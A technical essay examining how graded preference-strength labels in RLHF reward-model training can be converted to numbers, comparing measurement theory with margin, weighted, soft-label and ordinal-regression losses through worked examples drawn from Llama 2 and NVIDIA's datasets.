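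A developer could copy the exchange design by giving an annotator the worse answer to each of two prompts and letting her upgrade only one. Her choice shows which difference she finds larger, without relying on strength labels. Answers to unrelated prompts should also be more independent of one another than kitchen appliances are.

Strength labels rely on introspection instead, which Suppes and Winet considered acceptable in some fields, such as welfare economics. The difficulty is that people's judgements may not satisfy the axioms for utility differences. Lambert says that essentially none of the related axioms behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be intransitive when the choice is complex. Drift and intransitivity would also violate the axioms for differences. Small violations would still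 leave an approximate scale, but nobody can tell how small they are without checking.

Psychologists have often skipped such checks too. Suppes and Zinnes complain that experimenters who asked people to find midpoints between tones seldom tested whether the midpoints were consistent with one another. For example, if b is halfway between a and c, c between b and d, and d between c and e, then c should also be halfway between a and e.

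### Why a few levels give only part of the ordering

Strength labels rank utility differences coarsely. An annotator who marks A as "much better" than B and C as "slightly better" than D has in effect ranked the first difference above the second, provided she uses the labels the same way both times. When two comparisons have the same label, their differences are left unranked. If annotators use three levels equally often, this happens for a third of comparisons paired at random. Those differences aren't necessarily equal, since one "better" may be nearly "slightly better" and another nearly "much better".

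Suppose an annotator ranks four answers A, B, C and D from best to worst and labels all six pairs. She labels each answer "slightly better" than the next one down and "better" than the one two places down, and she labels A "much better" than D. Her labels could be the same whether the answers were evenly spaced in utility or had a large gap between B and C.

| Pair | Label | Difference if the answers are evenly spaced | Another possibility |
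|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Slightly better | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | Slightly better | 1 | 5 |
| C over D | Slightly better | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | Better | 2 | 6 |
| B over D | Better | 2 | 6 |
| A over D | Much better | 3 | 7 |

In both columns, every "better" difference is larger than every "slightly better" one and smaller than the "much better" one. The labels would still fit if the middle gap were 500 instead of 5, because the difference between A and C would still exceed the difference between B and C by 1.

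Comparing more objects narrows the range of possible spacings. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three objects at 1, 1.5 and 3. Even if the observer knows the complete order of the differences, fixing the first two numbers leaves the third free to take any value above 2. With 20 or more objects and no extreme gaps, the order of the differences comes close to fixing the spacing. Suppes and Winet's six appliances were too few to satisfy their axioms, but adding items would give better and better approximations. For a finite set, judgements that two differences are equal are especially useful, but strength labels do not contain them. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) works out mathematically how such judgements can determine the steps between ranked objects.

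Coarse labels could reveal a good deal about spacing if an annotator used fixed thresholds and labelled a long chain of closely spaced answers to the same prompt. Preference datasets rarely have that structure. In HelpSteer2-Preference, each task is a single pair of answers to one prompt, so the adding axiom cannot be applied, because it concerns differences that share an answer, such as A to B and B to C. OpenAI's rankings of four to nine answers for InstructGPT did contain chains. Collecting strength labels within such rankings would reveal more about spacing than collecting them for the same number of separate pairs.

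With separate pairs, all the information about relative size comes from comparing labels across prompts, and usually across people. These comparisons work only if an annotator uses "much better" for the same amount of improvement in a recipe as in a poem. Suppes and Winet's theorem concerns one individual choosing among one set of alternatives at one time, so it gives no reason to expect different annotators to use the same unit of utility.

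Suppes and Zinnes describe a laboratory method that could help. An experimenter constructs a standard set of stimuli in which neighbours differ by equal amounts, then places every other stimulus between two members of the set, as a chemist does with a box of standard weights. The equivalent for strength labels would be to show every annotator a few reference pairs that are evenly spaced in preference strength. The main difficulty would be finding reference pairs that work equally well for recipes and poems.

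### Intensity, confidence and agreement

All of this assumes that annotators use a level to report how strongly they prefer an answer, meaning the size of the difference in utility. They may instead use it to report how confident they are, as on OpenAI's summarisation scale, or how many other people they think would make the same choice. Three comparisons of answers about bread dough illustrate how these meanings differ.

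| The two answers | Intensity | Confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same explanation, but one leaves out the resting time | Small | High | High |
| Same facts, but one is full of jokes | Large for many people | High | Low |
| Different accounts of gluten, one wrong in a way only a chemist would notice | Large for anyone who knows | Low | Low |

An annotator reporting intensity would choose "slightly better" for the missing resting time, while one reporting confidence or expected agreement would choose the top of the scale. For the jokes, an annotator reporting intensity or confidence would choose a high level, and one reporting expected agreement would choose a low one. If annotators answered different questions, the same number would stand for different quantities, and no coding of the levels could fix the dataset.

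Llama 2's lowest level, "negligibly better / unsure", fits both two nearly identical answers and the two accounts of gluten. The reward model's near-chance accuracy at this level does not show which kind of pair is more common, because both would be hard to predict. Nearly identical answers should get similar rewards, but the accounts of gluten should get very different ones, and the doubt is about which account should get the higher reward. Pulling those two rewards together trains the model to treat a mistake about gluten as unimportant.

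Signals that annotators give without being asked have the same problem. Kaufmann and colleagues use response time as one sign of preference strength, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. They caution that some annotators are quicker than others and that complex tasks take longer, so a slow choice may reflect a small difference, a difficult text or a careful reader. A developer who wants to separate intensity from confidence could ask annotators how sure they are and, separately, how much better the chosen answer would be if they are right.

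### From choice frequencies to distances

Developers can observe agreement by counting choices, but they have to ask about the other two. To convert those counts into utility differences, they need a theory of why choices vary. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed one in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), 25 years before the Bradley-Terry model.

Thurstone assumed that the impression an object makes is not the same each time. For an answer A, the impressions follow a normal distribution around a mean μ(A), and on each occasion the judge prefers the answer that makes the stronger impression. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, every answer has the same standard deviation s. If the impressions are also independent, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × s, so

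P(A preferred to B) = N( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / (√2 × s) )

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. A preference share of 76% corresponds to a distance of one standard deviation s, 92% to two and 98% to three. Bradley-Terry has the same form with the logistic function in place of N.

The choice of function matters little for moderate shares and more for extreme ones. If one unit is the distance between two answers when 73% of people prefer the better one, answers that divide people 99 to 1 are 4.6 units apart under Bradley-Terry and 3.8 under Thurstone's model. This difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the noise.

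Suppes and Zinnes show that choice frequencies can determine the spacing of utilities without an assumed normal or logistic function. If A beats B less often than C beats D, one can assume that the utility difference between A and B is smaller than the difference between C and D. This gives the ordering of differences that the axioms require, and if the axioms hold, the frequencies determine the spacing. A developer can check some consequences of this assumption. For instance, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

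But a distance derived from choice frequencies measures a utility difference in units of noise. Suppose the missing resting time lowers an answer's utility by 0.2, and judges' impressions of that difference vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference is two standard deviations, so about 98% of judgements favour the complete answer. Now suppose the mistake about gluten matters 25 times as much, a difference of 5, but judges understand the subject so poorly that their impressions vary with a standard deviation of 20. Only 60% of judgements favour the correct account. A model that assumes equal noise for all pairs will assign a much larger utility difference to the resting time. Choice frequencies therefore measure intensity only when the noise is about the same from pair to pair, and strength labels are most valuable when the noise varies.

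### The dispute over treating ordinal data as metric

Researchers in many fields code ordered answers as 1, 2, 3 and analyse them as if they were lengths or weights. Stevens himself did not want to ban this. He wrote that most of the scales psychologists used widely and effectively were ordinal, and that computing means on them had a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results. But he asked for caution in drawing conclusions.

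The psychometrician Frederic Lord went further in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). In his parable, a professor runs a machine that sells shirt numbers to football players, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. The professor thinks it is absurd to average shirt numbers, since they only serve as names. A statistician averages them anyway and shows that a fair machine would hardly ever produce such a low mean. When the professor protests, the statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from. The mean was useful for testing whether the machine was fair, though it gave no information about the players.

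Lord's point can be used to defend much of what developers do. "Training with the codes 1, 2, 6 gave a more accurate reward model than training with 1, 2, 3" is a claim about the result of a procedure. Because the codes are specified in the claim, recoding the labels can't change whether it is true. Suppes and Zinnes make a similar concession for mental tests whose scores correspond to no established scale. One can treat a score as a count of correct answers and justify the test solely by how well it predicts something important, such as success at college. Developers can justify strength codes in the same way, but that doesn't justify the further claim that the resulting rewards measure how much better one answer is than another.

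Geoff Norman's *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* (2010) defends the usual methods as robust. Norman argues from decades of earlier studies that standard tests on means keep their error rates close to nominal even when the data are skewed and coarse. He also compared ordinary correlations with rank correlations, using patients' answers on ten-point scales. The two were almost identical, even after he merged the answers into four uneven categories.

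That result extends to strength labels, but it offers less protection than it seems to. If annotators use all six signed options equally often, labels coded 1, 2, 3 and labels coded 1, 2, 6 have a correlation of 0.96, so switching between them would barely change an analysis based on correlations. Yet the new system's total was −1 under the first coding and +2 under the second. Highly correlated codings give similar results for most differences across a whole dataset, but they can still give different results when rare large wins are weighed against frequent small losses.

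The best evidence that people space numbers sensibly comes from Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*. They used surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades to test whether people's numerical ratings of their feelings predicted their later behaviour. A single rating predicted behaviour better than a combined set of economic and social variables. People who reported lower satisfaction were more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood later, and the relationship was roughly linear, so a step near the bottom of the scale changed the chance of leaving by about as much as a step near the top.

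This is empirical evidence for even spacing, whereas Lord's parable defends only the arithmetic. Differences between the scales limit its relevance to strength labels. Survey respondents chose among numbers, which may lead people to space their answers evenly, whereas annotators choose among phrases such as "slightly better". NVIDIA's guidelines also tie those phrases to types of fault. In addition, the straight line relates ratings to the probability of an action, and even steps in probability are not even steps in log-odds.

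In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) found that recent articles in leading psychology journals routinely analysed ordinal ratings as metric. They showed with simulations and real ratings that this can produce false alarms, missed effects and reversed effects. In a reversal, the group with the higher mean rating has the lower mean on the underlying quantity. Averaging several ratings did not reliably solve the problem. They recommended models that estimate thresholds and are closely related to the ordered logit model.

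Even when the thresholds are evenly spaced, the pair of answers with the larger average latent difference can receive the lower mean label. Suppose that every annotator moves from one level to the next at latent differences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and that the labels run from −3 to 3 with no 0. For one pair, the annotators' latent differences are normally distributed with a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For another, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 2. The mean label is 2.65 for the first pair but 2.11 for the second, because annotators who see a very large difference can choose nothing above 3, while those who see little or none pull the mean down. Coding the levels at equal intervals therefore does not guarantee that mean labels rank pairs correctly, particularly when annotators disagree.

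Bond and Lang (2019) showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that even a model with estimated thresholds cannot establish which of two groups is happier on average unless the groups' happiness has exactly the same variance, because the model has to assume a shape for the distribution of happiness. Suppose happiness is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in one group, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the other. The first group is happier on average. If each person's happiness h is replaced with e^h and the thresholds are transformed in the same way, everyone gives the same survey answer as before, but the means become about 4.5 and 6.9, so the second group is happier on average. Bond and Lang reversed the standard findings in nine prominent areas of happiness research with transformations that they considered plausible.

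Norman's results do not resolve this objection, because a test for a difference in mean codes can have the right error rate even when the codes are the wrong measure. Kaiser and Oswald's approach comes closer because it also uses observations of people's actions. A transformation that leaves every survey answer unchanged may still make the relationship between happiness and action nonlinear, and someone who expects a linear relationship then has a reason to reject the transformation. That expectation is an assumption about how feelings lead to actions, but people can use evidence to argue for or against it.

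Developers of reward models can easily get such a second observation. When several annotators judge the same pair, a developer can compare how often they prefer the better answer with the strength levels they chose. This comparison can give the levels a spacing in log-odds. However, that spacing measures how much annotators agree, so it measures the intensity of their preferences only if pairs at different levels are about equally noisy.

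## Turning levels into margins, weights or probabilities

Developers have mostly skipped that comparison and chosen a number for each strength level by hand. They then subtract that number from the reward gap in the training loss, multiply the loss by it, or treat it as the probability that the reward model should predict.

These methods differ in how strongly they change the reward gap, d, during training. The gradient here is the change in the loss per unit change in d. Training moves d against the gradient, so a negative gradient widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer. Because the reward model's parameters affect each of these losses only through d, a strength level can change the size or direction of the update from a pair, but it gives the model no information about why the chosen answer is better.

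| Method | Loss for one label | Gradient in d | Number attached to the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(d) | −σ(−d) | None |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | −σ(m − d) | Margin m |
| Scaled | −w log σ(d) | −w σ(−d) | Weight w |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | σ(d) − p | Target probability p |

The size of the plain gradient, σ(−d), is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the rejected answer, so it is close to zero when the model already scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one. The next table shows how the other losses change the gradient for a pair marked "significantly better", using a margin of 3, a weight of 3 and a target probability of 0.95. A positive number means that the update widens the gap between the two scores.

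| Current gap d | Plain | Margin 3 | Weight 3 | Target 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

When the reward model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one, a margin adds almost nothing, because the gradient of the plain loss is already close to the maximum for a single label. The margin matters most for pairs in the right order, and at a reward gap of 3 it makes the gradient ten times as large. A weight of 3 triples the gradient at every gap. With the soft label, the gradient falls to zero at a gap of about 2.9, and training narrows any gap wider than that.

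### Margins

Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference in the loss for Llama 2's reward model, so that the model would score answers further apart when annotators found them more different. *Llama 2* reports two sets of margins. The larger margins are 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". The smaller ones are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Both sets are evenly spaced, with steps of 1 and 1/3 log-odds respectively.

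Subtracting m shifts the loss curve to the right by m. A pair with a margin of 3 and a gap of 3 has the same loss, 0.69, and the same gradient, −0.5, as a pair with no margin and a gap of 0. The loss falls smoothly through d = m and keeps falling as the gap grows, whereas a hinge loss such as max(0, m − d) reaches zero at the margin and stays there. Wang and colleagues describe the margin loss as assuming that the gap should be at least as large as the margin, which fits a hinge loss better.

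The margin therefore doesn't set the gap. If annotators disagree about which answer is better, the best gap depends on both the margin and how they split. Suppose a share of annotators prefers A, the rest prefer B, and all choose the same strength level.

| Share preferring A | Best gap, m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
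| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 2.71 | 3.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 4.08 | 5.08 |

With a margin of 3, the best reward gap can be anything from 0 upwards, depending on how much annotators agree. In the lower rows, each extra unit of margin adds close to one unit of gap once the margin is large, so evenly spaced margins tend to produce evenly spaced rewards. But the margins add that spacing to a quantity that already depends on agreement, so the gap no longer equals the log-odds of the choice. When 75% of annotators prefer A and all of them say "significantly better", the reward model fitted with a margin of 3 predicts that 98% will prefer A.

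Meta's lowest level has a margin of 0, which gives the plain loss, so it does not pull the two rewards together. If annotators consistently mark a kind of answer as "negligibly better", the gap between the rewards will keep growing during training, only more slowly than with a larger margin.

The size of the unit also matters. Meta's two codings have the same ratios between levels, but they give different losses with different best gaps. A developer who knew that "significantly better" meant exactly three times the utility difference of "slightly better" would still have to decide how many log-odds to assign to one level, because log-odds depend on how noisy people's choices are.

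Afsharrad and colleagues object that no mathematical model of how people assign levels stands behind the margin loss. For a constant margin there is one. Liu and colleagues describe an extension of Bradley-Terry by Rao and Kupper (1967) that allows ties. In their model the probability that A wins outright is

P(A wins) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + λ e^r(B)) = σ(d − log λ)

where λ is at least 1. The negative logarithm of this probability is the margin loss with m = log λ. The larger the margin, the more ties the model predicts. Two equally good answers would tie 46% of the time with a margin of 1 and 91% of the time with a margin of 3.

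The tie model does not justify Meta's version. Llama 2's annotators could not declare a tie, and the margin depends on the level they chose, whereas the tie model fixes λ before anyone judges the pair. The objection that the loss is not a likelihood therefore holds for margins that vary with the label, although such a loss can still train a useful reward model.

Meta also found that the margin pushed its reward models' scores towards two separate clusters, one high and one low, and that the larger coding did so more strongly. The gradients in the table above would explain this, since a margin keeps widening gaps that the plain loss would leave alone. Meta suggested further work on calibration because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

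### Weights

NVIDIA's scaled loss multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 without changing the reward gap. Wang and colleagues explain that a weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times in the data, and that it makes the update from that pair three times as large.

Neither changes the best gap when all the labels agree. If every annotator prefers A, no finite gap is best, with or without the extra copies. When labels conflict, let W(A) be the total weight of the labels for A and W(B) the total for B. The two sides balance when W(A) σ(−d) = W(B) σ(d), so the best gap is

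d = log( W(A) / W(B) )

The result is a weighted vote converted to log-odds. Multiplying every weight by 10 doesn't change this result, so weights, unlike margins, have no unit to choose. It also barely affects the course of training with an optimiser such as AdamW, which NVIDIA used and which rescales its own updates.

When annotators disagree, the weights change the result only if one side's labels are stronger than the other's. If 75% of annotators prefer A and both sides use the same mix of levels, the weights cancel and the best gap is log 3, or 1.10, as it is with the plain loss. If one side's labels are stronger, the best gap has the same sign as the summed level codes, so the scaled loss has the same recoding problem.

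Labels can also conflict across pairs, when the reward model cannot distinguish two pairs that annotators judged in opposite directions. The weights then determine which pair the model fits better. NVIDIA's data contain only this kind of conflict, because its processing left one label per pair.

Weights have another effect because training stops before gaps become infinite. NVIDIA trained its Bradley-Terry models for one pass through the data, after finding that more passes led to overfitting. A simple calculation can illustrate the effect by assuming that each pair has its own gap, which starts at 0 and grows at a rate equal to the push on it, and that training stops when the gap for a pair with weight 1 and no margin reaches 2.90.

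| Coding of the three levels | Gap at the lowest | Gap at the middle | Gap at the highest | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1, 2, 3 | 2.90 | 3.62 | 4.04 | 0.72, 0.42 |
| Weights 1, 3, 10 | 2.90 | 4.04 | 5.28 | 1.14, 1.24 |
| Margins 1, 2, 3 | 3.81 | 4.73 | 5.67 | 0.92, 0.94 |

INF-ORM, an open reward model that also has a scaled loss, uses weights of 1, 3 and 10. In this calculation, these unevenly spaced weights produce almost evenly spaced gaps, while the evenly spaced weights 1, 2 and 3 do not. Once a gap is wide, it grows roughly as the logarithm of the product of weight and training time, so equal ratios between weights give equal steps in reward. INF-ORM's ratios are nearly equal, at 3 and 3.3.

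Real reward models share their parameters across pairs, so their gaps will not follow these numbers closely. The calculation still shows that a developer cannot read the assumed spacing of utilities directly from the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels when they conflict, but this does not imply that its utility gap is three times as large.

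Wang and colleagues defend the scaled loss mainly by comparing its value with that of the margin loss. Suppose an annotator marked a pair "much better" and the reward model ranks it correctly with a gap of 1. The margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They argue that such a high loss on a correct prediction could move the model away from it. However, the gradient of the margin loss with respect to the gap is −0.88, so training on this pair widens the gap. Their concern makes more sense for other pairs, since widening this gap may use parameters that the model needs elsewhere.

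They understate how much more heavily the scaled loss penalises serious mistakes than the margin loss does. At a gap of −3 on a "much better" pair, the scaled loss is 9.15, about 50% more than the margin loss of 6.00. The size of its gradient with respect to the gap is 2.86, nearly three times the margin loss's 1.00. A developer who mainly wants the reward model to stop making its worst mistakes therefore has a reason to prefer weights to margins.

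They also suggest that weights make training more robust, because annotators pick the wrong answer more often when the difference is slight. On this reading, the weight measures how reliable a label is, which would justify larger weights for stronger levels without assuming anything about the spacing of utilities. A developer could choose the weights by measuring how often annotators reverse their choice at each level. But if an annotator accidentally selects "much better" for the wrong answer, a weight of 3 triples the effect of that mistake on training.

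The mix of levels can also change during a project. As Llama 2's answers improved, Meta's annotators used "negligibly better / unsure" much more often and "significantly better" less often. With a fixed weight for each level, pairs from later batches would count for less on average, even though they come from the models the developer is still trying to improve.

### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the annotator's definite choice with a probability p that the chosen answer is better. The gradient with respect to the reward gap d is σ(d) − p, which is zero when the reward model predicts exactly p. Each label therefore has its own best gap, log(p / (1 − p)), even when every annotator agrees. The loss can also be written as −log σ(d) + (1 − p) d, which is the plain loss plus a penalty of 1 − p per unit of gap. The penalty is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 0.35 when p is 0.65.

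Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this use of strength levels to Apple's 2024 report on its foundation models. Their example assigns four levels targets of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. These targets are evenly spaced in probability but not in reward.

| Level | Target | Implied gap | Step from the level below | Target if gaps were multiples of 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | – | 0.65 |
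| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.21 | 0.92 |

The top step is 2.5 times as large as the bottom one. The developer may not have intended this, since round probabilities can easily seem like the neutral choice. The two columns of targets never differ by more than 0.03, yet the implied gaps at the top are 2.94 and 2.48, because small changes in probability affect the gap most near certainty. Raising the top target from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase its gap from 2.94 to 4.60, a larger change than the distance between "negligibly better" and "better".

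Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, work in the opposite direction. They begin with a number m for how much better the chosen answer is and set the target to

p = σ(γm)

where γ is a positive constant. The best gap is then γm, so equal steps in m give equal steps in reward. This comes closer to the equal-spacing assumption than any of the other losses. If m is the level k, the formula says that a pair at level k should have a gap of γk, which is exactly c × k with c = γ. Margins and weights change the push on a gap without ever giving it a target.

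γ fixes the unit. With γ = 0 every target would be 0.5, and as γ grows the targets approach 1 and the loss approaches the plain one. Kim and colleagues chose γ by testing which value gave the best accuracy on held-out data. A value chosen in this way makes the reward model predict winners well, but other people's choices at each level might fit a different one.

Their m came from ratings of single answers rather than from strength labels. In one dataset, GPT-4 had rated each answer from 1 to 10, and m was the difference between the two ratings. In the other, m came from Reddit users' votes on each reply. Differences between these ratings always add up, but strength labels may not. If three answers score 9, 7 and 4, the differences are 2, 3 and 5, and a reward model can match all three targets at once by setting each reward to γ times the rating.

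When each pair is labelled separately, a reward model may be unable to match all the targets at once. Suppose an annotator marks A "slightly better" than B, B "slightly better" than C, and A "better" than C. Under the targets in the table, the first two gaps are 1.10 each, which puts A 2.20 above C, but the target for "better" is 1.73. The fitted rewards can only be a compromise. The annotator's labels may still be consistent, because the conflict is between the numerical targets.

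Using differences between ratings also assumes equal spacing, because it treats the step from 3 to 4 on GPT-4's scale as equal to the step from 8 to 9. Reddit votes depend on how many people read a thread as well as on quality, so the same difference in quality may produce a difference of five votes in a quiet discussion and 500 in a popular one.

Besides conveying preference strength, soft labels can reduce overfitting. Kim and colleagues point out that a target of 1 encourages overfitting because it requires an infinite reward gap. When they trained a language model with direct preference optimisation, the implicit reward gap on held-out pairs rose sharply in the third pass through the data with targets of 1, but stayed moderate with soft targets. Softening every label by the same amount did not help in their tests, so the differences between targets seem to have mattered too.

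### When soft labels are justified

The case that Liu and colleagues make for allowing ties rests on a condition under which a soft-label loss finds the correct gaps. Let Z be the number attached to an annotator's label for answers A and B, from 0 for a certain preference for B to 1 for a certain preference for A. The condition, which they call marginal unbiasedness, is that for every pair

average of Z = share of the population that prefers A

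Individual labels may be far from the true share as long as their average matches it. This is called the "wisdom of the crowd", after a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907. The average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

The condition is sufficient because the soft-label loss is linear in the label. At a fixed gap d, raising Z by 0.1 always lowers the loss by 0.1 × d. The average loss over many labels therefore equals the loss at the average label, and it is smallest when the predicted probability equals the true share. If the loss were curved in the label, the spread of the labels would also affect the best gap.

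If the scale runs from 0 to 1, some pattern of labels always satisfies the condition. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for labels that satisfy it, a graded scale is at least as good as a binary one on a standard measure of how easily a model can fit noise in its training data.

The experiments do not test whether people produce such labels. A trained reward model supplied the population shares, and a computer drew labels that average to them, so the condition holds by construction. The favourable results therefore show what graded labels could contribute if human annotators met that condition.

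Ordinary binary labels meet the condition if annotators are a random sample of the population and each one reports a personal choice, coded 1 or 0, because the average label is then the share that prefers A. Attaching softer numbers to personal choices breaks the condition. Suppose 75 of 100 people prefer A, and everyone marks their favourite as "slightly better", which is given a target of 0.75. The labels are then 0.75 for 75 people and 0.25 for the other 25. They average 0.625 instead of 0.75, and the best gap is 0.51 instead of 1.10. The disagreement is counted twice, once through the people who chose B and once through the softened target.

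The average is right in this case only if all 100 people mark A as "slightly better", including the 25 who prefer B. The guideline that Liu and colleagues propose does require this, because it ties the level to a share of the population, so annotators have to estimate other people's choices. Most annotation instructions call for a personal judgement, so a developer can't assume that existing labels meet the condition.

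When annotators use labels to report intensity, converting the labels to probabilities can give targets that are too low. If 98% of people prefer the bread answer that includes the resting time, but call it only "slightly better", the correct reward gap is 3.9 in log-odds, while a target probability of 0.75 for that label gives 1.10. A developer may prefer the smaller gap because the missing time is a minor fault, but the reward then represents intensity, and the target is no longer the probability that a person prefers that answer.

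The scale can also make the condition impossible to meet. With targets from 0.05 to 0.95, the average label cannot exceed 0.95, so the gap cannot exceed 2.94 even for a pair on which everybody agrees. The condition also concerns what people prefer, which may differ from what is true. If most people would choose the wrong account of gluten, labels that match the population perfectly will train the reward model to favour the mistake. A common misconception leads most people to the same wrong answer, so their errors don't cancel out as they did in Galton's competition, where people erred in both directions.

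Developers could test the condition on a sample of pairs by asking one group of annotators only which answer they prefer and another group for a strength level. For each pair, the average of the numbers assigned to the second group's levels should match the first group's split.

### Four annotators and one pair

Suppose three annotators mark A as "slightly better" than B, and a fourth marks B as "significantly better" than A. Let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B. Each loss is lowest at the value of d where the gradients from the three labels favouring A and the one favouring B cancel.

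- **Plain loss.** Three labels favour A and one favours B, so d = log(3/1) = 1.10.
- **Margins 1, 2, 3.** The condition is 3σ(1 − d) = σ(d + 3). At d = 1.71 both sides are about 0.99.
- **Weights 1, 2, 3.** The labels for A have a total weight of 3 and the label for B also has a weight of 3, so d = log(3/3) = 0.
- **Weights 1, 3, 10.** The totals are 3 and 10, so d = log(3/10) = −1.20.
- **Soft labels.** "Slightly better" gives A a target of 0.75. "Significantly better" for B gives B a target of 0.95 and A a target of 0.05. The average target for A is (3 × 0.75 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.575, so d = log(0.575 / 0.425) = 0.30.

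So the same labels can imply that A is clearly better, slightly better, equal or clearly worse. The next table adds Meta's smaller margins and soft labels evenly spaced in reward, and its last column gives the reasons for the differences.

| Loss | "Slightly" / "significantly" better | Best gap for A | Predicted share choosing A | "Slightly better" labels needed to cancel one "significantly better" |
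|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | +1.10 | 75% | 1 |
| Small margins | 1/3, 1 | +1.18 | 77% | 1.3 |
| Large margins | 1, 3 | +1.71 | 85% | 1.3 |
| Soft labels, even in probability | 0.75, 0.95 | +0.30 | 58% | 1.8 |
| Soft labels, even in reward | 0.73, 0.95 | +0.24 | 56% | 2.0 |
| Weights 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 0 | 50% | 3 |
| Weights 1, 3, 10 | 1, 10 | −1.20 | 23% | 10 |

The best gap has the sign favoured by the labels with the larger total gradient magnitude at a gap of 0. Under the large margins, that magnitude is σ(1) = 0.73 for a "slightly better" label and σ(3) = 0.95 for a "significantly better" label, a ratio of 1.3. Under the soft labels, the magnitudes are 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, a ratio of 1.8. Under a scaled loss, the ratio is that of the weights. Three weak labels outweigh one opposing strong label when the ratio is below 3.

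With the weights 1, 2 and 3, the ratio is exactly 3, which produces a tie. As with summed codes, adding the same amount to every weight or subtracting it breaks the tie. The weights 2, 3 and 4 give a gap of +0.41, and 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 give −0.51.

Margins make the lead of A larger, even though the strongest label is for B, because no single label can push with a force greater than 1 under a margin loss. The fourth annotator's label is already close to that limit, while margins can still greatly increase the push of the other three labels. Even if the fourth annotator's margin were infinite, the best gap would still be +1.69. No choice of margins at or above zero can overturn a majority of two to one or more, because at a gap of 0 each label in the majority pushes with at least 0.5 and each label in the minority with less than 1.

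Only the plain loss reproduces the observed split of 75%. A developer who uses any of the others is choosing to make the reward represent something besides how often each response is chosen. That may be right, because the first three annotators may have barely noticed a difference while the fourth spotted a dangerous error. In that case B should score higher, as it does with the weights 1, 3 and 10. But the fourth annotator may also have unusual taste, or may have clicked on the wrong side of the scale. The four labels are the same in every case, so the coding fixes in advance how much a strong dissenting opinion counts.

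That decision can come even earlier if the labels are combined before training. NVIDIA's procedure would keep only the three labels for A and record a single "slightly better". Under the plain, margin and scaled losses, the gap would then widen for as long as training continued, whatever number was assigned to that level. The soft label would instead set the gap at 1.10.

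## Estimating the spacing or using only the order

A developer does not have to choose numbers for the preference-strength levels in advance. Ordinal regression estimates the boundaries between levels from the labels, while other methods use only whether one preference is stronger than another. Both approaches still make assumptions about size.

### Thresholds on the reward gap

Ordinal regression assumes that an annotator who compares A with B perceives a difference equal to the reward gap d plus some random noise. The annotator then reports the level whose range contains the perceived difference. The thresholds, written ζ, are the ends of these ranges. If the noise follows the logistic curve, the perceived difference falls below a threshold ζ with probability σ(ζ − d). The probability of a level with lower threshold ζ and upper threshold ζ′ is therefore

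P(level) = σ(ζ′ − d) − σ(ζ − d)

Statisticians call this the ordered logit or proportional odds model. *Order Matters*, a paper on models for ordered responses, traces its derivation to 1967 but gives most credit to Peter McCullagh, who named it the proportional odds model in 1980. McCullagh wanted to analyse ordered categories without assigning scores to them, and reward modelling faces the same problem with strength labels.

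A scale with a tie and three levels in each direction could have thresholds at ±0.4, ±1.2 and ±3.0. For a pair with a gap of 1 in favour of A, σ(0.4 − 1) is 0.35, σ(1.2 − 1) is 0.55 and σ(3 − 1) is 0.88. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probabilities of the labels.

| Label | Range of perceived differences | Probability at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B much better | Below −3.0 | 0.02 |
| B better | −3.0 to −1.2 | 0.08 |
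| B slightly better | −1.2 to −0.4 | 0.10 |
| Tie | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.16 |
| A slightly better | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.20 |
| A better | 1.2 to 3.0 | 0.33 |
| A much better | Above 3.0 | 0.12 |

Each level now stands for a range instead of a single amount. "Slightly better" spans 0.8 log-odds and "better" spans 1.8, while "much better" has no upper end.

### Graded comparisons before reward models

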